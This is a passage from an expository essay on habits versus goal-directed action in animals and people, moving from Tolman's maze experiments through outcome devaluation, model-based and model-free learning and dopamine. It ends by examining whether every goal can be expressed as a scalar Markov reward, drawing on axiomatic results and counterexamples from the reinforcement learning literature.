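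This objection is strong against Thorndike's form of the law of effect but weaker against Dennett's, because an inner test of what would happen next also looks forward. Dennett could add that the mountaineer got his sense of balance from evolution and from years of practice in which bad steps had bad results. Elzinga's point can stand even so, because a skill produced by selection need not work by selection when it is used. The mountaineer may cross the ice without comparing several possible steps, much as a driver keeps a car in its lane by correcting small errors as they begin to appear.

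## Habits and goal-directed action

A rat that presses a lever for food may be reacting to the lever, or it may want the food and know how to get it. Both explanations predict that the rat will press, so watching it press doesn't show which is correct. For about a century, psychologists have looked for situations in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

Thorndike chose the first explanation after watching cats escape from puzzle boxes. A new cat would claw, bite and squeeze for eight or ten minutes before it happened to work the catch, and over many trials it stopped making the useless movements. On his theory, the cat never learns that the movement leads to food (Blaisdell, 2017, *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*). Blaisdell writes that if a child learned to lift the lid of a cookie jar this way, the behaviourist should expect the child to answer "I dunno" when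 asked why. Supporters of this view often compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*).

The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought that animals act for a purpose and expect particular outcomes. He tested this mostly with rats in mazes, as the behaviourists did.

### Learning a maze without food

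In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze of T-shaped junctions, with one correct route and many dead ends. They counted how many dead ends each rat entered on its daily run. One group found food at the end every day, a second group never did, and a third group found food only from day 11 onwards.

The third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. If food strengthens correct turns, these rats should have started learning on day 11 and improved as gradually as the first group had. Instead, from day 12 on they did as well as the rats that had found food from the start, and perhaps slightly better. Tolman concluded that they had learned the route during the ten days without food but had lacked a reason to use it. He called this latent learning. On his account, reward mainly affects whether an animal uses what it knows.

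Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and listed among their persistent errors the claim that the experiment proves learning doesn't need reinforcement. The rats without food also improved somewhat, as Ormrod (2008) notes in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, so something may have been rewarding them. An experimenter took each rat out of the maze when it reached the end, which it may have liked, and running into dead ends may have been mildly unpleasant.

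A weak reward of this kind could explain the slow improvement, but it doesn't easily explain the sudden one. If ten days of weak reward had produced only weak habits, one meal should not have made them strong by the next day. A defender of the older theory could say that the rats ran more carefully once they expected food, but that explanation relies on expectation, which the theory left out.

Other experiments from Tolman's laboratory also suggested that rats expect particular outcomes. In one, rats ran nine times to a goal box containing bran mash, which they like, and on the tenth run found sunflower seeds there instead. On the eleventh run they were slower than rats that had found sunflower seeds every time. The slower group had received better rewards in the past, so the strength of past reward cannot explain the difference, which looks more like disappointment.

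In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to follow a roundabout path to food, then blocked the path and opened 18 other alleys. Ormrod explains that if a rat had only learned to respond to the old alley, it should choose one of the alleys right beside it. Few did, and the rats most often chose an alley that led more directly to where the food had been. Tolman took this as evidence that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. Jensen objects to treating such a map as the only explanation of latent learning.

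The maze experiments count against the claim that past reward produces everything an animal knows, but they don't rule out that reward influenced how the rats used their knowledge. The third group ran the maze efficiently only after food appeared, so reward may have governed its behaviour on day 12.

They also share a weakness. When experimenters add food to a maze or replace it with something worse, the rat meets the new outcome right after running, so the outcome could change the response directly, as Thorndike would expect. To rule this out, experimenters need to change the outcome's value while the rat has no chance to run or press a lever.

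### Changing what the outcome is worth

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they paired the food with a mild toxin that upset the rats' stomachs, until the rats were very reluctant to eat it. Finally, they put the rats back with the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered food. Psychologists call this last condition extinction and the whole procedure outcome devaluation. The rats were now reluctant to press from the start of the test.

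Each part of the design removes an alternative explanation. Pressing had never led to illness, so illness had not punished it. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing now led to something bad. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual version of the design, in which a second group gets the same food and the same toxin on separate days, so illness alone does not explain the result. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

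A rat might still press less because the illness had made it wary of everything in the box. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained each rat to press a lever for one outcome and pull a chain for another, using sugar solution and food pellets. They then paired one of these outcomes with a toxin. The rats cut back on the action that had earned it and kept performing the other. In 1998 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson got a similar result without poison. Their rats pressed one lever for a salty solution and another for a lemon-flavoured one. After drinking as much as they liked of one flavour for an hour, they pressed less on the lever that had earned it.

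The other main test changes the link between action and outcome and leaves the outcome's value alone. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical version, in which a rat learns to press a lever for pellets and the experimenter then delivers pellets whether or not it presses. The rat presses less. Psychologists call this contingency degradation, and they measure the link as a difference between two probabilities:

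ΔP = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome without the action)

ΔP is the probability of a pellet when the rat presses minus the probability when it doesn't. If a pellet follows 60 per cent of presses and never comes otherwise, ΔP is 0.6. If pellets are just as likely when the rat does nothing, ΔP is zero, and a rat that knows pressing gains it nothing has good reason to stop. Thorndike's law does not easily explain why it would stop, because food still closely follows many of the presses and should keep strengthening them.

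According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, researchers now call an action goal-directed if it passes two tests. The action must change when its consequences change in value, and also when it no longer causes them. This definition is useful because researchers can apply it without knowing what a rat experiences. It also sets a fairly low bar for having a goal, since an animal can pass both tests without being able to reflect on its goals or choose new ones.

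### Stored values and worked-out consequences

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of learner that behave differently in a devaluation test. Suppose pressing a lever brings food worth 10 and pulling a chain brings sugar water worth 6. After both learners have practiced extensively, an experimenter pairs the food with illness, making it worth nothing. Both learners then choose between the lever and the chain, without receiving any food or sugar water.

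| Learner | What it consults about the lever | What it consults about the chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 10 | 6 | Lever |
| Working out consequences | Brings food, now worth 0 | Brings sugar water, worth 6 | Chain |

The first learner is *model-free*. It keeps one number for each action and updates that number when the reward differs from what it predicted. The number 10 doesn't record that the reward was food, so the illness can't change it until the learner presses the lever again and the result is worse than expected. The second learner is *model-based*. It records what each action leads to and looks up the outcome's present value when it chooses.

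The model-free learner keeps choosing the lever only briefly if its stored values continue to change. If it corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error each time, the lever's value falls from 10 to 9 after one unrewarded press, then to 8.1, and to about 5.9 after the fifth. The learner then prefers the chain too. An experimenter who looked only at the end of a long test could mistake this preference for knowledge of the outcome, so the early choices matter most.

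In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain uses both a model of consequences and stored values for actions, and relies on whichever is more certain in a given situation. A model makes good use of limited experience, because one fact about a food can change the value of every action that leads to it. But working through a long chain of consequences takes effort and can introduce mistakes. Stored values are quick to use, though they need many trials to become accurate. This would explain why an animal might start out goal-directed and become habitual with practice. It would also explain why rats with two actions and two outcomes might stay goal-directed for longer, since they have more to learn and less experience of each part.

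In 2011, Daw and colleagues published a test for people that is now usually called the two-step task. The person picks one of two symbols, A or B. A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent, and B does the reverse. On the second screen, the person chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

Unusual trials are the informative ones, because the two kinds of learner respond to them differently. Suppose someone picks A, lands on blue by chance and wins. A simple model-free learner will be more inclined to pick A again, because it was followed by a win. A model-based learner will be more inclined to pick B, because blue now looks better and B is more likely to lead there. If the chance of winning is, say, 0.7 on blue and 0.4 on pink, then picking A gives a 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49 chance of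 winning, and picking B gives a 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61 chance.

People appeared to use both stored values and model-based calculation. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as stored values would predict, but the effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen. Brain activity that the researchers had expected to reflect only stored values also showed signs of model-based calculation. These results fit the idea that people combine the two methods, but they are weaker evidence for two separate systems in the brain, because a single process could use both kinds of information.

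Both methods use reward. The model-based learner turns away from the lever because it compares 0 with 6, not because it is reacting to the lever, which looks the same as before. A model of the box could predict where each action leads without giving the learner any reason to prefer one result to another. A goal-directed press, unlike a habit, is therefore still governed by reward. So an objection to reward learning based on the rigidity of habits doesn't apply to an animal that presses because it wants the food.

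Rats often seem to learn the value of an outcome from experience too. Blaisdell reports that in most cases a rat that has become averse to a food presses less for it only after tasting it again, and that some of Adams's early experiments found no devaluation effect because the rats had no chance to do so. If so, a rat that knows the lever brings food and has been sick after eating it may keep pressing until it finds out that it no longer likes the food.

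### Dopamine and prediction errors

Correcting stored values requires a signal that a prediction was wrong, and many neuroscientists think that dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release to influence others, provides one. In *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas describes experiments in which Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from single dopamine neurons in macaques. To get a sip of juice, a thirsty monkey might have to learn which of two levers to pull when a light flashed.

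The neurons normally fired at a moderate rate. When a monkey first got the juice, they fired faster. Once the monkey had learned that the light signalled juice, they fired faster at the light and no longer at the juice. If no juice followed the light, they fired more slowly than normal. Neurons that responded only to juice would have kept firing faster whenever it arrived.

The pattern closely resembles the temporal-difference error in the corridor example, which shrank at the rewarded step and appeared at the step before. Once the agent fully expects a reward of 10, receiving it gives an error of 0 and missing it gives an error of −10. Dayan and Read Montague noticed the match between the recordings and this error. The match is impressive because computer scientists had developed the method to solve a prediction problem, without using these recordings.

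Agüera y Arcas warns against concluding that the brain follows this method exactly as computer scientists wrote it down, and says recent experiments suggest that dopamine carries more information than the error in predicted reward. For example, in an experiment published in 2017, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues showed rats pairs of cues unrelated to food, in an arrangement where the rats would normally fail to learn that one cue led to the other. When the researchers triggered a brief burst of dopamine activity at the right moment, the rats did learn the link. The researchers tested this by later pairing the second cue with food, after which the rats expected food when they met the first.

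This result makes it harder to treat dopamine as a signal for model-free learning alone. The rats learned which cue followed which before either had any connection with food, and a model needs that kind of knowledge. Dopamine may signal surprising events more generally, with unexpected reward as one important kind. So even if a burst of dopamine accompanies all of an animal's learning, that would not show that the animal learns only about reward.

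### When practice produces habits

Rats form habits. In a 1908 experiment, rats that knew a maze well ran into the end wall after the experimenters shortened an alley. *Investigating habits* reports that in devaluation tests, rats with moderate training press a lever less after the food has lost its value. Rats with much more training often keep pressing for food they would refuse to eat. According to Bouton, control also seems to move from one part of the striatum, a brain region, to another as a habit develops.

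The amount of practice does not fully explain why habits form. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone, when presses sometimes earned pellets. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the pellets had been paired with illness. In other experiments, where the lever was available for long stretches without a tone, about 360 rewarded presses had been enough to produce a habit.

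The difference seemed to depend on how predictable the reward was. In the experiment with 66 sessions, the rats earned a pellet in only about half of the tones. The researchers also compared two groups with the same total number of rewarded presses. Pressing became a habit in rats that earned at least one pellet in every tone, but stayed goal-directed in rats that earned pellets in half the tones. Bouton suggests that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing once it can fully predict the result, and that behaviour without attention becomes habit. His account has at least one exception. When the cue was a lever sliding into the box, habits formed whether or not the reward was predictable, and the researchers don't fully understand why.

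Habits are also less permanent than the word suggests. Bouton reports that moving a rat to a different box, or giving it an unexpected reward, can make its pressing goal-directed again, so the rat still knew what pressing was for. This result is hard to reconcile with a recent theory that habit learning erases that knowledge. Bouton thinks the habit suppresses the knowledge in the place where the rat learned the habit.

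Researchers have had more trouble producing habits in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised more kept responding for a reward that had lost its value. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five failed attempts between 2011 and 2016 to show the effect of extra practice. Two used a task in which people avoided something unpleasant, one looked for slips of action, and two repeated the task from Tricomi's study.

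In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) instead changed the link between action and reward. In their first experiment, 50 students saw shapes on a screen and could press a key once a second to earn coins. During training, a press paid off 60 per cent of the time and waiting never did. Over three days, each student practised with one shape in 24 two-minute blocks and with another in six. The researchers then changed the rule without warning, so that waiting paid off 90 per cent of the time while a press still paid off 60 per cent of the time.

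A strong habit would have kept students pressing after the rule changed to make waiting better. Pressing fell from about 90 to 38 per cent of the available seconds for the heavily practised shape, and from 88 to 36 per cent for the less practised one. Four times as much practice had made almost no difference, and two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice. The students varied widely in how well they judged the new rule, so some who kept pressing may not have noticed that waiting was better.

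These failures don't mean that people have no habits. Three days of pressing keys is very little practice compared with years of driving the same way to work, and a student in a laboratory has few other things to think about. But the failures weaken the idea that repeated reward reliably turns human action into mechanical reaction. Animals don't always form habits after repeated reward either. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that many devaluation studies found no habit even after extensive training.

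Habits are hard to identify partly because researchers usually infer them from a lack of change in behavior. An animal that keeps pressing a lever after the food it earns has been devalued may be acting from habit, but it may also have failed to learn that the food is bad or forgotten which lever brings which food. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that nobody had established a test that gives positive evidence of a habit. They trained rats to make one response to one signal and a different response to another, with both earning the same food. After the food had lost its value, the rats still made the response that matched each signal. This is better evidence of a habit because the signal determined their response and the food's value made no difference.

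### Whether habits contain values at all

The two-learner account treats a habit as a choice based on a stored value. In *Habits without Values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued instead that doing something in a situation makes an animal more likely to do it there again, whatever the outcome. On their view, reward matters because it leads the animal's goal-directed system to repeat the action, and repetition builds the habit.

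The two accounts often predict the same behaviour, because animals tend to repeat actions that are rewarded. They would predict different behaviour if an animal had often repeated a less rewarding action. Suppose a rat gets 10 units of reward from a lever and 6 from a chain, but the experimenter removes the lever for several weeks and the rat pulls the chain thousands of times. When the lever returns, a learner that compares stored values should go back to it, since 10 is still more than 6, whereas a habit built by repetition would favour the chain. Miller and his colleagues showed with a computer model that such habits can reproduce the main laboratory results, including responses that survive devaluation. Their account also explains why people in choice experiments tend to repeat earlier choices more than the rewards would justify.

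Anne Collins extended the challenge to human reward learning in 2025. She reanalysed seven data sets from experiments in which people learned by trial and error which response to make to each of several pictures. Researchers commonly explain such learning with stored values that rise and fall with reward. Collins found that two other processes together explained the data better. One was working memory, which briefly holds a few recent facts, such as which key was right for which picture. The other was a slower process that built habit-like links between pictures and responses. Neither process on its own was a standard reinforcement learning method.

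If Collins is right, people can seem to be gradually learning the value of each action when they are partly remembering what worked and partly repeating what they have done. A reward-learning formula may therefore describe behaviour well without resembling its causes. Her results come from fairly simple tasks with quick feedback, and they leave open whether people store values in other settings. Reward still matters in her account, because people need feedback to know which answer to remember.

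### Planning by association

Some animals prepare for future situations, and many researchers have thought this requires an ability to consider the future. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans saved tools they would need hours later to get food. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar behavior in ravens. The birds learned to open a box with a tool and to exchange a token for food. Then, when neither the box nor the person who accepted tokens was there, they chose the useful object from a selection and kept it for later.

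In 2018, Johan Lind tested whether a simpler kind of learning could produce these results. He simulated both experiments with a model that learns from associations and stored values but cannot imagine future events. The simulated animals reproduced the main patterns in the ravens' and apes' choices.

The model relies on the same effect that made the sound of Skinner's food dispenser a reinforcer. A raven that has often used a tool to get food may come to value the tool itself. When someone later offers it the tool among other objects, the raven can take the object with the highest stored value without thinking about the box. It may pass up a small treat for the tool if it values the tool more.

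In Lind's simulations, learners without foresight could choose the right tool in advance, so that choice alone doesn't prove that an animal has thought ahead. The simulations don't show that ravens and apes actually choose tools this way. The simulated animals depended on earlier experience with the tools, so the explanation would be less convincing for an animal that chose a suitable tool it had never used or seen in use.

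A devaluation test could help distinguish habit from goal-directed action in ravens. While the tool that opens a box of food was out of sight, an experimenter could let a raven eat its fill of that food or make it averse to it. The raven would then choose between that tool and one that opened a box with a different food. It should still take the first tool if it valued it only because of past success, but take the other if it was thinking about what the tool would get it.

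## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

A devaluation test can show that an animal wants a particular food, but it can't show whether a single number could represent everything the animal wants. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. Under this hypothesis, every goal or purpose can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time.

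Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if the hypothesis is true and intelligence is defined by the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy defines it, then a machine able to maximise any reward would be intelligent. The reward hypothesis itself is only about what a reward can describe. Sutton and three colleagues later proposed the broader reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is about intelligence and its abilities.

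### A reward for any policy

One version of the hypothesis is true of anything that behaves in a fixed way. For any policy, one can write a reward function that gives +1 when the agent takes the action the policy specifies and −1 for any other action. Over ten steps, an agent that follows the policy gets 10, and each departure lowers the total by 2. The policy is therefore optimal for this reward. The same method works for the rat that keeps pressing when it is full, and even for a stopped clock, which gets +1 for every minute its hands stay still.

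This method cannot always make the policy the only optimal one. Suppose a robot's policy covers every room in a house, including a cellar the robot can never enter. Another policy that differs only in the cellar earns the same reward.

More seriously, such a reward explains nothing about the agent's behavior, because one has to know the behavior before writing the reward. Bowling and colleagues add that if a goal is just a policy, achieving the goal takes no more computation than carrying out the policy. Intelligence would then play very little role in achieving goals.

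### Preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues instead begin with what an agent, or its designer, wants to happen. They define a *history* as a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as everything a rat sees and does in one session in Skinner's box. A goal is a preference between histories. Since an agent often can't be sure what will happen, the goal must also rank gambles, such as an even chance of either of two histories. The goal doesn't include a description of the environment, so the agent still has to work out how to bring about the histories it prefers.

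Bowling and colleagues then ask when such a goal can be captured by a Markov reward, which is a reward for each step that doesn't depend on anything earlier. A step is one observation and the action that follows it. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
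| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before A and B multiplies the gap between them by γ, a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on the step |

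The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Together they guarantee that every history has a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain the independence axiom with a coin that someone has tossed but not yet revealed. The agent gets C if the coin landed heads, and its choice of A or B if it landed tails. The choice only matters if the coin landed tails, so an agent that prefers A to B should choose A.

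These four axioms are enough to define a kind of reward, where the reward for each new step is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But to calculate it, the agent may have to remember everything that has happened to it. The fifth axiom removes the need to remember the whole history.

The fifth axiom can refer to the size of a gap, even though preferences only put things in order, because gambles make it possible to compare sizes. If an agent is indifferent between an even gamble on A or D and an even gamble on B or C, then it prefers A to B by as much as it prefers C to D.

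When all five axioms hold, the utility of a history follows this rule:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is a step, h is the history that follows it, and t·h is the two together. The reward for the step is r(t), and a history with no steps has a utility of 0. In the corridor from the first section, where γ is 0.9, the last step has a utility of 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, and the whole corridor has a utility of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If a side door gave a reward of 8 immediately and ended the run, the agent would still prefer the corridor. If γ were 0.7, the corridor would have a utility of only 7, and the agent would prefer the door.

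The main part of the proof starts from the utilities given by the first four axioms, with r(t) as the utility of the step t alone. The difference in utility between a history h and the empty history is u(h). Putting t before both histories changes the difference to u(t·h) − r(t), which the fifth axiom requires to equal γ(t)u(h). Adding r(t) to both sides gives the rule.

### Wanting exactly one coffee

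For example, a goal can fail when an agent wants exactly one cup of coffee. One cup is worth 1, while no cups and two cups are both worth 0. If drinking a cup is always the same step, its reward must be 1, because a history with one cup is worth 1. The rule then gives two cups a utility of 1 + γ × 1. For this to equal 0, γ would have to be −1, which the fifth axiom doesn't allow.

If γ were negative, the first cup would reverse the agent's preference for coffee over no coffee. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use the term *memorylessness* for the requirement that the past never reverses a preference about the future. Bowling and colleagues show that, given their other four axioms, the fifth is equivalent to memorylessness if γ may be any number from 0 upwards.

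The agent's designer can solve the problem by letting its observations record whether it has already had a cup. The first and second cups are then different steps. With a γ of 1, a reward of 1 for the first cup and −1 for the second gives two cups a utility of 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. (A third cup would cost another 1, so if three cups should also be worth 0, the agent has to count to two.)

The coffee goal requires very little memory, but other goals require more. An agent that wants never to repeat a conversation has to keep a record of every conversation it has had. Each observation could include the entire history, but then the agent would never be in the same situation twice, which would make it much harder to learn from experience. So the fifth axiom seems to restrict how much an agent can forget rather than which goals it can have.

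### Tasks that fit no reward on single steps

Two years before this theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. They proved this for each of three ways to specify a task: listing acceptable policies, ranking policies, and ranking sequences of situations and actions.

In a summary DeepMind published under the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that has to go all the way round a grid, clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether it should step clockwise depends on which way it was already going, but its position on the grid doesn't show this.

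A simple example shows why some goals can't be written as a reward. An agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and has to press a different colour in each room. The acceptable policies are red–blue and blue–red. Each button adds a fixed amount to a policy's total reward. Together, red–blue and blue–red use the same four buttons as red–red and blue–blue, so the two pairs have the same combined total. If red–blue and blue–red both earn the highest possible total, red–red and blue–blue must earn it too, so no reward can make only the acceptable policies optimal.

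Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in small environments with four situations and three actions. In nearly all conditions, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. Rewards could express fewer sets when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, though the researchers warn that this pattern may depend on the environments they used.

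A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem when the person designing the reward doesn't know which environment the agent will be in. For a known environment, Abel and colleagues found an efficient method that checks whether any reward fits the task and, if so, constructs one.

They tried the method in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. Alice accepted only two policies, both very cautious near the fire. An agent that learned from the constructed reward quickly adopted one of them. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour, so a natural-looking reward may not express what the designer wants.

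Bowling and colleagues accept the counterexamples and explain which of their conditions each one breaks. Abel and colleagues also describe a case like the robot and the cellar, where two policies differ only in a situation that never arises. Since both policies lead to identical histories, someone who prefers one of them isn't expressing a preference about what happens. The task with the buttons breaks the fifth axiom, but an agent that remembers which button it last pressed can learn it from reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes the 2021 result as a limit on one way of writing goals down. This seems right for the buttons, because the task is easy to state and requires the agent to remember only one extra fact.

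Some goals that involve risk can also be written as rewards if the agent has more memory. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal chance, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. It wants a total that is high on average but doesn't vary much. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 but varies between 1 and 2. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. An agent that dislikes variation enough will choose the opposite, which requires remembering the first amount.

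### Values that resist comparison

Memory doesn't help if an agent has no preference to express. Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to find them incomparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed whether values such as justice and mercy can be compared. A judge may think that neither a strict sentence nor a lenient one is better, without thinking they are equally good. If they were equal, any small improvement to the lenient sentence should make it better, but the judge may still feel unable to say which is better. A reward can't represent this, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

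In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan apply the same worry to ordinary experiences, asking how one could use a single scale to measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They also quote Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length.

The judge has to pass some sentence, so her choice may not show which she prefers, though a defender could argue that it does. One can write a reward that fits her choice, but one can do that for any policy, so this version of the hypothesis explains nothing. If incomparable values are part of what people mean by goals, the objection refutes the claim that *all* goals fit a reward. It doesn't apply to goals where the agent can always say which of two outcomes it would rather have.

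People also break other axioms. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that human choices often depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal differs from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, since a person may pursue a consistent goal badly. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test on people, because a defender can count any choice that breaks an axiom as a mistake.

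Some people who break independence don't think they have made a mistake. In the usual version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, people first choose between a certain million dollars and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. Many of the same people then prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. In each choice, both options include an 89 per cent chance of the same result, which is a million dollars in the first choice and nothing in the second. The two choices are otherwise identical, and independence requires people to ignore the shared part.

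Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan take the case as evidence that the independence axiom excludes some risk-sensitive goals. A defender of the axiom could say that getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than simply getting nothing, because the person will regret it. That would remove the inconsistency. But if we can redescribe outcomes whenever a preference breaks an axiom, the axioms no longer exclude much, and we learn less from knowing that a goal satisfies them.

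### Several objectives at once

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that intelligent agents usually have several objectives that conflict. An animal has to eat, drink and avoid pain, and no one of these is its overall aim. They therefore think a reward should be a list of numbers, one for each objective. Sutton and his colleagues had already pointed out, in reply to such worries, that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

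Vamplew and colleagues answer that weights can't produce every sensible compromise. Suppose a taxi can take three routes. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 for both. If speed has a weight of w and comfort has a weight of 1 − w, the routes score 10w, 10 − 10w and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the third route never has the highest score, whatever the weights, even though many passengers would choose it.

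A weighted sum is too limited here, but another way of combining speed and comfort into a single number works. If the designer scores each route by the lower of its speed and comfort scores, the routes get 0, 0 and 4, and the taxi takes the balanced one. When speed and comfort build up over a long journey, the taxi has to keep track of both totals, so it again needs memory.

Their other example is harder to answer. In it, safety always comes first, and speed matters only between equally safe trips. A fast, safe trip is better than a slow, safe one, and both are better than a crash. Continuity requires some gamble between the fast trip and the crash to be exactly as good as the slow trip. But the gamble is worse than the slow trip if there is any chance of a crash, and better if there is none. The two are never equal, so no reward fits this goal, however much the taxi remembers.

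It isn't clear how many real goals have this form. People who say safety comes first still take taxis, which suggests they accept a very small risk to save time. A reward with a very large penalty for crashing would fit their preferences fairly well.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that learns about speed and comfort separately can adjust at once when a passenger is in a hurry, whereas one that has only received the combined score may have to learn again, like the model-free learner whose food has lost its value. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and argues for eliminating the reward function, partly because maximising reward makes solutions hard to interpret. These are reasons to build agents differently, but they don't show that a goal cannot be written as a reward, since a reward may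 express a goal exactly and still be a poor way to teach it.

### The argument from survival

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) agree that having many drives doesn't refute the hypothesis, because one formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into a single number. They object to the hypothesis on two other grounds.

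Hamidi and Deacon argue that the final goal of living things is to persist long enough to reproduce, and that this goal breaks completeness. Evolution keeps producing organisms that survive in different ways, and there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. But completeness is about one agent's preferences, and neither grass nor a grasshopper has to rank the two. Also, if an organism simply either persists or doesn't, we can give those outcomes values of 1 and 0, which is a complete ranking. Hamidi and Deacon could reply that evolution isn't trying to maximise anything. That is true, but then persistence may not be a goal at all.

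Their other argument is stronger. Many drives have lethal limits, so they think that an animal treats such a drive as a condition to satisfy, not as an amount to maximise. They give the example of an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death within a budget. Suppose that the budget is an average risk of 1 per cent a day:

| Plan | Average food | Average risk of death | Within the budget? |
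|---|---|---|---|
| Forage boldly every day | 10 | 2% | No |
| Forage cautiously every day | 4 | 1% | Yes |
| Forage boldly half the time, otherwise stay home | 5 | 1% | Yes |
| Forage cautiously half the time, otherwise stay home | 2 | 0.5% | Yes |

Cautious foraging is better than bold foraging, because bold foraging exceeds the budget. But if the animal stays at home half the time, bold foraging is better for the other half. Mixing both plans with the same alternative reverses the preference, which violates independence. The best plan is to forage boldly half the time and stay at home otherwise. No reward can make this plan better than both bold foraging and staying at home, because the expected reward of a mixture is an average of the two and can't be higher than both.

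Animals may not have goals like this. An animal could instead treat death as a very bad outcome and weigh it against food, which a reward can express. To tell the two apart, a biologist would have to find animals that mix their behaviour in the way the budget predicts. Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to errors about particular features of an outcome, not just to one overall error. This suggests that brains don't rely on a single number to learn, but a single number could still describe an animal's preferences.

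### Goals that determine what is rewarding

All these arguments start from a given goal and concern whether a reward can match it. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that people's goals determine what they find rewarding. They imagine two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other trying to win a slalom race. The skiers notice different things, consider different movements, and count different results as successes.

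They cite experiments to support each part of this claim. When monkeys judged either the colour or the movement of the same dots, activity in the prefrontal cortex depended on which they were judging. Marathon runners' satisfaction with a race depended on the target time they had set beforehand. People can also treat a new and otherwise neutral outcome as a success, and learn from it, if it fits their current goal. This last finding matters most here because a new outcome can't have become rewarding through earlier pairings with food or money.

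A defender of reward could reply that people in an experiment want to do well and please the researcher, so they may value the new outcome because it brings approval, which they already found rewarding. Molinaro and Collins themselves suggest that people choose goals by their expected value, as when someone decides to become a doctor partly because of the salary. They admit that this makes the theory somewhat circular, since goals determine rewards and rewards help determine goals, but they think the circularity may help explain habits and addiction.

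The body's needs offer one way out of the circle. In a theory that Molinaro and Collins discuss, food is rewarding because it reduces the gap between the body's present state and the state it needs. A pellet therefore rewards a hungry rat but not a full one. The rat doesn't have to learn from reward that it needs food, because evolution gave it that need. This explains hunger well, but it is harder to see how it would explain why someone wants to finish a Sudoku puzzle.

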